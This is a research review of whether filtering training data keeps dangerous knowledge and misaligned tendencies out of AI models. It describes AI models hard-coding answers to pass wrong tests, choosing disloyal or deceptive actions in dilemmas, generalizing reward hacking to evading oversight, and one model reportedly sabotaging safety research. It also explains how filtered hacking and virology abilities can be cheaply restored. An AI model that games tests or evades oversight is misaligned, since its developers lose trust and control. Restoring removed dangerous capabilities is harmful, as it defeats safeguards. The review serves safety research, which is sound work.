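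The clearest public data from a very large model concern hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyberattack-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate doubled, but it still completed most of the test and did better than its predecessor.

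This looks much worse for filtering than the results in biology. Recomposition is a natural explanation, because attacking software uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. But the comparison can't show how much recomposition contributed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the model may have learned about hacking before Moonshot applied the new filter. The filter may also have missed relevant data.

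O'Brien became more doubtful about filtering during 2026 and now worries that the 2025 study gave "a too rosy picture" of it. The study played down the danger of supplying a model with missing information, on the grounds that anyone who could search for it could use it without the model's help. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. By late 2026, AI agents were running experiments around the clock and greatly speeding up the work even of people who already knew how to do it. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but not to remain effective as models improve. O'Brien therefore wants developers of open models to invest in methods that also stop a model from learning or reasoning about a dangerous subject after release.

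## How easily can missing knowledge be put back?

Resupply gives a model the excluded material after training, so unlike recomposition it brings in information from outside. It is easy for much the same reason that recomposition is possible. The model still has most of the primitives, so if it already knows English and general biology, it only has to learn what is particular to the excluded subject.

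A small experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) gives an idea of how much the primitives help. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they fine-tuned versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task where each began at about 50% accuracy. A pretrained version that had not been trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps, while a version that started from random weights had not learned it after 1,000.

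### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein models provide the most complete measurements of what it takes to put missing knowledge back. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in known chains. Developers usually publish these models' weights. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes data filtering as the safeguard these developers rely on to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering as a reason why publishing the weights is acceptable.

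The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left many viruses out of its training data. In an earlier study, Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the missing viral genomes, which improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much of that fine-tuning had restored.

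Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models from scratch in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with the AI Security Institute. They started with 49.5 million protein sequences and, for each filtered model, removed one of four sets, each containing the set above it in the table.

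| Excluded set | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| The same, plus non-viral proteins that resemble them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest set therefore removes some indirect evidence as well as the direct evidence. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. At the largest size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

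Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left the rest of their ability almost unchanged. Error here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct amino acid. The filter raised error on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, so the largest model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower (e^−0.173 ≈ 0.84). When similar non-viral proteins were also removed, the increase was about 0.26. Error on non-viral proteins never changed by more than 0.008. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models became much better at viral proteins as they got larger, while filtered models improved more slowly.

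Two other tests gave similar results. In one, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. For viral proteins, the correlation between these rankings and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 at 3 billion weights, with no clear effect below 650 million. In the other, a simple program used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. Its precision on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points at the largest size.

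These averages combine very uneven effects across viral families. In the largest model, the retrovirus family alone accounted for about 77.5% of the extra error on viral proteins. The unfiltered models had been best at this family and rather poor at many others, so there was little ability on those others for the filter to remove.

The narrower filters give some evidence about recomposition. When the researchers removed only some viral families, models with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, and training on other viruses did little to make up for the missing ones. However, a model that can't infer the excluded material from the rest of its training data may still learn it quickly from examples.

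### Recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering the largest model's ability to predict amino acids was the most expensive case. It took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. At the same rate, recovery cost about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and less than 15 cents for the two smallest.

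The recovery was nearly complete, though it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. After the same further training on mutation measurements, the largest recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart differed by no more than 0.001 in average correlation on held-out viral tests.

The filtered model regained some of the lost ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning it only on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but only 33% on a second set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Still, keeping viral data from users would not stop them from recovering part of the ability, because training on permitted data can improve a skill that also applies to viruses.

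Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. Their tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

They also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They read the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues report on two chips as covering four fine-tuning runs, so one run would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50. However, such a run did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one, so full recovery might cost more. The estimate also assumes that a suitable set of documents is readily available, which Maiwald and colleagues caution may not be true. For protein models, computing is most of the cost because most viral protein sequences are public. For other subjects, the documents may be harder to obtain than the computing, as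 O'Brien and colleagues also expect, and some people may not have the skill to fine-tune a language model.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Restoring the missing knowledge took more effort in larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford had reported what looks like the opposite for language models trained without medical text. Their larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining computation, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

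Part of the disagreement comes from how much pretraining data each study used, because fine-tuning is measured as a share of it. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share for a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also removed medical documents, shows the effect of giving larger models more data. It used about 20 tokens of pretraining data per weight, and its filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning at 113 million weights and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. The amount hardly changed, but as a share of pretraining data it fell about twelvefold.

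The rest of the disagreement seems to be real. The figures in the protein study work out to 0.3–0.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning at 150 million weights and 0.9–1.0 billion at 650 million, so the protein models needed more data as they grew, whereas the medical ones did not. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster at each step, but they started further behind the unfiltered model. The trend is less clear for the largest model, whose range of 0.8–1.3 billion tokens overlaps with the one for 650 million weights. Its recovery still took more computation, because each token required 4.1 times as much.

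### What a perfect filter leaves undetermined

Rosati and colleagues prove that even a perfect filter does not guarantee slow relearning. Suppose the excluded documents are a random sample, independent of everything the model trains on. The trained weights then contain no information about that sample, so the mutual information between the two is zero. But this describes the model only at release, and the speed of relearning depends on how its weights respond to new examples.

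A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference. It receives an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs abx. The excluded skill is to repeat the input, so the correct output is x. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer, whatever b is. Half the squared error on any example is ½(ab − 1)², and one step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes the weights to

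a_new = a + (1 − ab)b,  b_new = b + (1 − ab)a

Before fine-tuning, a model with a = 0 and b = 1 behaves identically to one with a = 0 and b = 0, and neither model's output contains any information about the answer. A single step of fine-tuning takes the first model to a = 1 and b = 1, which makes it perfect. The second model never learns, because neither of its weights ever changes.

The weight b represents a retained primitive. When it is 1, the model already has useful information about the input and only has to start using it. Training on permitted data will often build such a connection because other tasks need it, and filtering out examples of the excluded skill does not prevent this.

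The proof rules out a guarantee based only on the absence of information, but removing data may well still slow relearning in practice. Rosati and colleagues also found, in short fine-tuning runs on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered model's advantage could nearly disappear, or even reverse, without any change in how either model behaved at release. The result concerns further training and does not affect limits on what a model can answer beforehand.

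### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

If a filter does not determine how fast a model can relearn, a developer could try to slow relearning directly. Rosati and colleagues' BERT-Tiny experiment suggests this is possible. A model that had learned the task and then had it removed from its weights took about 252 steps to relearn it, more than three times as many as the model that had never seen the task. But the protection was fragile, and in one run a change that took little compute, made before fine-tuning, cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

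Glarou and Jaggi build suppression into pretraining. They first remove the documents with the most medical content, which make up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which adjusts the weights to make medical text harder to predict. The ordinary steps in between can repair much of the damage to the model's other abilities.

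The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

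Applying RMU, a standard unlearning method, to the filtered models after pretraining raised the requirement by less than half at every model size. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents roughly doubled it at the largest size. Suppression raised it far more than either method and had little effect on performance on general text, though it reduced the largest model's performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

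Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are still small. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. At the chip speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, one H100 would process them in less than a minute. After a longer attack, a model with token-level filtering and no suppression had about the same error on medical questions as the suppressed model. The comparison across sizes is also slightly uneven, because the researchers used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability.

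Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression works. In terms of the two-weight model, it may push b towards zero, so that fine-tuning has to rebuild a primitive before the model can use it. That would also explain some of the harm to performance in biology, which shares primitives with medicine. They did not try every kind of attack, and the BERT-Tiny result is a reason to test whether an easy change would remove most of suppression's advantage.

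### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues take a different approach, called knowledge localization. The model trains on the unwanted subject, but the developer steers what it learns about that subject into a small group of reserved weights and later deletes them. In their main experiment, the researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

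The main advantage is protection against unwanted text that the labels miss. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in the subject, such text also tends to change them more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the weights that remained after deletion had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

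Localization makes missing knowledge little harder to put back than strict filtering does. After the deletion, the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model at biology. A model trained without biology or the neighbouring sciences needed the same amount, and one trained without biology alone needed 85 million. A model scrubbed with RMU needed only 13 million. These results suggest that deleting the right weights leaves a model roughly as it would have been without the data, and still able to learn the subject. Localization also made training on general text about 6% slower, and none of the models had more than 254 million weights.

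A follow-up paper, *Modular pretraining enables access control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), describes a model with 800 million weights that keeps four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, in separate modules. By switching modules on or off, a developer can make it perform like any of five models trained on differently filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between retained and removed abilities widened with size, much as it did with filtering. A developer could include a module for specialists and leave it out of the public version. Anyone with suitable data could still teach the public version that subject.

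### Supplying the missing concept in a prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can often restore removed knowledge by describing it in the prompt, and that this works even if the model never learned it. Their example is a model that knows six simple properties: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It combines them into three animals:

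- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can therefore define a new word as "a big, striped cat", and the model can reason about tigers under that name. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model would then lose its concept of a zebra.

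This is recomposition in which the user tells the model how to combine parts it already knows. Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples like this one and do not measure how often it works. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did answer questions well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction.

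The problem is more serious when the user has to supply less information. A user can explain "tiger" in one sentence because the model already knows the concepts needed to describe one. For a subject that rests on hundreds of experimental results, the user would have to include those results in the prompt or use a model that can search for them. Filtering should therefore be harder to undo through prompting when the missing knowledge is a large body of facts than when it is a short definition or a new use of familiar ideas.

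Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to block a subject also has to check the model's inputs and outputs. They expect this to be difficult too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and nobody can easily predict everything that follows from a set of harmless statements.

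## Does filtering prevent tendencies such as deception and cheating?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering may work less well against propensities such as deception and cheating than against precise knowledge. They proposed this to explain why their own filtered models resisted tampering well, while two other teams found that models filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones.

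Later experiments support part of this hypothesis. Removing text can weaken a tendency, but adding examples of good conduct weakens it much more. A model can also learn a tendency from training data that passes a filter.

### Toxic and harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, though training on them tends to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

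After the mathematics training, the model pretrained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained only on the safest text (a score of 0) complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The rate fell when they put such material back in altered form. Adding passages that a language model had rewritten to explain their context and dangers lowered it to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and moral lessons based on those dialogues lowered it to 20.0%. The 5-point rise from filtering is less certain than this fall, because it is a single small difference and the safest text also covers fewer facts.

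Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried the opposite of filtering. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The added text made the models more toxic at first. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 and one trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5.

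However, the 4chan model was easier to correct. The researchers used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Weak steering cut the 4chan model's score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3. Strong steering cut the clean model's score to 19.8, but it harmed that model's general ability to predict text more than weak steering harmed the 4chan model's. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to improve a finished model, also worked better on the 4chan model, which scored 27.5 afterwards, compared with 38.9 for the clean model.

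Li and colleagues think the reason is how models store rare concepts. In a tiny transformer, they found that a pattern with few training examples overlapped more with other patterns in the model's internal activity. If a filter makes toxic text rare, steering the model away from toxicity may therefore disturb unrelated concepts.

Before any correction, the clean model was still the less toxic of the two. Filtering's only drawback was that it made later safeguards less effective, so a developer can't judge a filter by testing the base model alone. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of harmful answers could make them produce more.

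### Text about AI systems

A language model is trained on many stories and essays in which an AI deceives its makers, and then a developer tells the model that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether such text makes a model more likely to behave like the AIs in it. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers or users.

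The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, a word filter removed most discussion of AI. It dropped every document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and any document that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "manipulates". This removed 9.3% of documents in the main stage of training and 7.9% in the final stage, and the researchers repeated other documents to fill the gap. For other models, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts either badly or well.

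The test had 4,174 questions, each a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the researchers made no artificial documents for those.

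The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives results after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with a prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
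| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| AI text removed, good conduct added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering reduced bad choices by about a third on the article questions and by nearly half on the textbook questions. So the hypothesis that filtering doesn't work on propensities is too strong if it means that filtering has no effect. But examples of good conduct reduced bad choices far more, and they worked almost as well without the filter. Further training also shrank the filter's advantage on the article questions from 14 points to 6. OLMo 2, another open model of similar size, made bad choices 8% of the time with the same prompt, so low rates were not unique to these methods.

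When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in an extra stage, about the last 1% of pretraining, the rate after further training was again 9%. A developer can therefore add good examples to an existing model, whereas filtering its pretraining text means training it again from scratch. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points, compared with 1 point for filtering.

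Stories with a kindly AI companion helped much less than documents about the specific dilemmas in the test. Those documents often described an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, so a filter that removed every mention of AI misconduct would also remove many of them.

After further training, the model that had seen documents showing bad conduct throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model exposed to more bad behaviour is easier to correct. But when Tice and colleagues added the documents only late in pretraining, the model chose the bad action 42–43% of the time after further training, more often than any other model in the study. They have no clear explanation for the difference.

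### What the remaining bad choices mean

With two options, a model that understood nothing would choose the bad action half the time. The filtered model's 31% therefore does not have to mean that it leans towards misconduct in 31% of situations. Suppose a model reliably prefers the good action on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. It then chooses the bad action at a rate of

(1 − k) / 2

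Rates of 45%, 31% and 9% give k = 0.10, 0.38 and 0.82 respectively. On this reading, none of the three models has any tendency towards misconduct, and they differ only in how often they prefer good conduct. But the filtered model would have the same average if it firmly preferred the bad action on 31% of the questions. Checking how often a model keeps its choice when the options are swapped would help to separate these readings, because a guess often changes. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders but report the average.

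A personality test gives some support to the explanation that the filtered model was guessing. It gave more answers typical of psychopathy and similar traits than the unfiltered model, which brought its answers closer to random choice. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Filtering may therefore remove bad examples without providing good ones.

Some of the bad choices may also come from documents the filter missed. The filter caught all 230 documents about hostile AI or other non-human minds in a hand-labelled sample, but the researchers had designed its word list to catch them all, so the result doesn't show how much the filter missed elsewhere. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text about machine learning, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing stories about bad AI.

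Recomposition could produce bad choices even with a perfect filter. The permitted text still describes many people who lie, seize power or resist dismissal, and each question describes an AI with a reason to do the same. A model only has to apply what it learned from text about such people to the AI in the question. The experiment cannot distinguish this from guessing or leakage.

A low rate on this test also doesn't mean a model is unable to misbehave. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the bad action less than 1% of the time. When they asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it chose the bad action 99% of the time. Their own models were too weak to be tested on long, realistic tasks, and they had the resources for only one training run for each version.

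### Cheating learned from honest answers

Developers can also filter the answers they use for fine-tuning, keeping only the honest ones. A 2025 experiment showed that this can backfire even if no dishonest answer gets through.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with tests that its program should pass, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises that test and returns the incorrect result needed to pass it. When the prompt encouraged cheating, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest by hand and fine-tuned the model on them, replacing the original prompt with one that did not encourage cheating.

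On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated more than it had before fine-tuning. When the researchers instead kept the encouraging prompt in the training examples, it cheated less than before. The training answers were honest in both cases, so the increase in cheating must come from something else in those answers that conflicted with the changed prompt.

The likely source is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of these reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one, it considered working around the incorrect results but then wrote a correct program. When the prompt includes an instruction to pass the tests by any means, such thoughts are a response to it. Training on the same thoughts without that instruction teaches the model to have them unprompted, and it may then act on them more often.

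This explanation is closer to recomposition than to hidden transmission, in which training data passes on a tendency that nobody could recognise by reading the data. The traces visibly contain one part of cheating, the aim of passing the tests, and the model can already write a program that passes them dishonestly. A filter that also checked the reasoning could remove many of these traces.

The researchers looked for hidden transmission by training other OpenAI models on the same answers, since a hidden signal should work mainly on the model that produced it. GPT-4o also cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. But all of these models cheated more than when the training examples kept the encouraging prompt, so the effect is at least partly due to the readable content. The effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so a hidden signal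 may have added to it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have been a clearer test, but the researchers did not report doing this. They also studied only one kind of task.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the effect. The model learned less cheating and deception when the prompt used in training was more permissive than the one used to generate its answers. The prompt paired with an example can therefore matter as much as whether the example passes a filter.

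### A preference carried by numbers

Hidden transmission occurs in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and when it fails. One model, the teacher, is given a prompt saying that it loves wolves, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then name a wolf much more often than it did before training.

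A very simple model shows how this is possible. Let a model's weights be a list of numbers w, and let its output for an input x be the sum w·x, which multiplies each weight by the matching feature of x and adds the results. Let t be the question about wolves. The teacher starts with the same weights as the student, but a change of c·t, with c positive, makes its answer to t higher. Now the student takes one training step of size η to imitate the teacher's output on an unrelated input x. Its weights change by ηc(t·x)x, so its answer to the question about wolves changes by

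ηc(t·x)²

A square is never negative, so the student's answer moves towards the teacher's unless x and t have no overlap (t·x = 0). The input x does not have to be about wolves. If the student started from different weights, imitating the teacher would also correct unrelated differences, which could move the answer towards the teacher's or away from it.

The simple model above does not predict how the effect varies in real models. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was weak or absent when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A large model may be flexible enough to learn the number patterns without also learning the preference.

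The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the best setting for the default prompt of Qwen, an open model, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without such a prompt in the test, the figure was only 12.9%. Llama 3.1, another open model, did not show the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. That makes it a smaller concern for pretraining, where developers train all the weights on text from many sources, but it still matters for fine-tuning on another model's output. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A filter that looks for mentions of wolves could not prevent this transfer, so a developer would have to consider which model wrote the data and what prompt it was given.

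### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

In emergent misalignment, a model learns bad conduct in one field and then shows it in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect after reinforcement learning. The effect was about equally strong in versions of GPT-4o with and without training to refuse harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues conclude that this safety training makes little difference to it.

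A model could learn from such data to misbehave only in the field it was shown. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn this narrow solution, but only with an added penalty on changes to its predictions. General misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable when the researchers disturb the weights. It also affects the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more, which suggests that the model already has a general idea of bad conduct before fine-tuning.

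Emergent misalignment is therefore a form of recomposition. The model applies a general tendency to subjects where the fine-tuning data never showed it, much as the harmless biographical details described earlier led a model to adopt a Hitler persona. Here the bad conduct does appear in the data, but only in one field, so removing examples from every other field doesn't prevent it from spreading to them.

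Removing stories about bad AI from pretraining did not stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport. One model had been pretrained on unfiltered data, one on filtered data, and two with added examples of good or bad conduct. All four became broadly misaligned. After the medical advice, the filtered model asserted that men should make most decisions in every area of life. After the financial advice, the model with added examples of good conduct recommended absolute censorship. The filter had removed text about AI, but the models could still have learned about bad conduct from text about people.

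Misconduct can also spread from minor cases to serious ones. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to cheat on artificial tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the researchers trained models only on tasks without oversight, cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks had similar structures, which probably helped the cheating carry over. Still, if a developer removes only the worst examples, the milder ones may teach much the same behaviour. Cheating that a model discovers through reward can also lead to other misconduct. Owain Evans, a co-author of several of these studies, told 80,000 Hours that an Anthropic model which had learned to cheat at coding later tried to sabotage safety research.

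Screening the fine-tuning data might not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues used medical data that answered ordinary health questions with plausible but dangerous advice, which a screen could miss if it can't detect medical errors. Fiction might also pass, because a story can openly show a character behaving badly without containing anything the screen counts as harmful. In both cases a careful reader could find the bad conduct in the data, so any resulting misalignment would be recomposition rather than hidden transmission.

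Training on good examples does not always remove bad behaviour that a model has already learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that researchers fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the usual test questions, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, the model still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. To find out whether a tendency is gone, developers therefore have to test the model with prompts like those in the data that might have taught it.

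## Can reinforcement learning assemble a behaviour that no example showed?

A model in reinforcement learning produces its own training examples, so filtering the original text does not firmly limit what it may later try and be rewarded for. In controlled tests, models learned combinations of skills that their training tasks had left out, but usually only if they had practised combining other skills or already produced a complete solution occasionally.

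### How reward multiplies a rare behaviour

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each task and a program scores them. As Fu and Liu explain, training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that task.

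A simplified calculation shows what this does to a rare behaviour. Let q be the share of attempts in which the model shows the behaviour. Let a be the chance that such an attempt earns the reward, and b the chance for any other attempt. Suppose that each round of training makes the model imitate its rewarded attempts exactly. The behaviour's new share is then

q_new = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The behaviour's odds, q/(1 − q), therefore grow by a factor of a/b in every round. If a is five times b, a behaviour that starts out in one attempt in a thousand appears in 76% of attempts after five rounds. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. Kong and colleagues prove that, in general, a behaviour is more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts if the model sometimes shows it and showing it raises the chance of reward.

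Data exclusion can lower q, but a and b depend mainly on the task and the scoring rule. If the filter leaves q even slightly above zero and the behaviour increases reward, training can reverse the reduction. A q of exactly zero stays zero in this calculation, but it can still rise in a real network because training on one task also changes how the model approaches others.

### A pattern removed from number puzzles

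In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed a whole family of solutions from reinforcement learning to see whether a model would still find them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing given numbers. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4, which has the pattern A × B × C + D.

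The researchers removed all training puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C or on 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these 14 contain A/B + C, and the other eight reduce to it after one step. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on the remaining puzzles. The table shows how often the model correctly used some of the removed patterns. For each pattern shown, the model gave 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles that called for it.

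| Removed pattern | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 | 269 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

Across all 15 patterns, correct uses rose from about 0.3% of answers to 20%. The recovery was very uneven, and the model still failed almost every time on some patterns.

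The experiment excluded the patterns only from reinforcement learning. Pretraining surely included such arithmetic, and before reinforcement learning the model already wrote A/B + C 1,335 times across the whole test, mostly on puzzles where it didn't work. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learned when to use the patterns. A few of the permitted puzzles may also have happened to have a solution of the excluded kind, and the model would have been rewarded for using it, but this should be rare.

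When the researchers excluded more patterns and trained on only a random half, more than 95% of all patterns still appeared in the finished model's answers. With a random 30%, however, only one training run in three succeeded, and none did when the researchers removed the hardest patterns. In the failed runs, the model ended up earning only the small reward for formatting its answer correctly. It didn't learn the excluded patterns because it didn't learn the game at all.

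### From single functions to combinations

The Countdown model could already produce the excluded patterns by accident. To create a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights first learned each function separately. It was then trained to apply one function to the result of another, but only with some of the functions. The researchers tested it on combinations of the remaining functions, which had never been combined in its training.

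After this practice the model solved 64% of the new two-function problems. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although it had practised only with two functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but left it below 25% for two functions and near zero for three.

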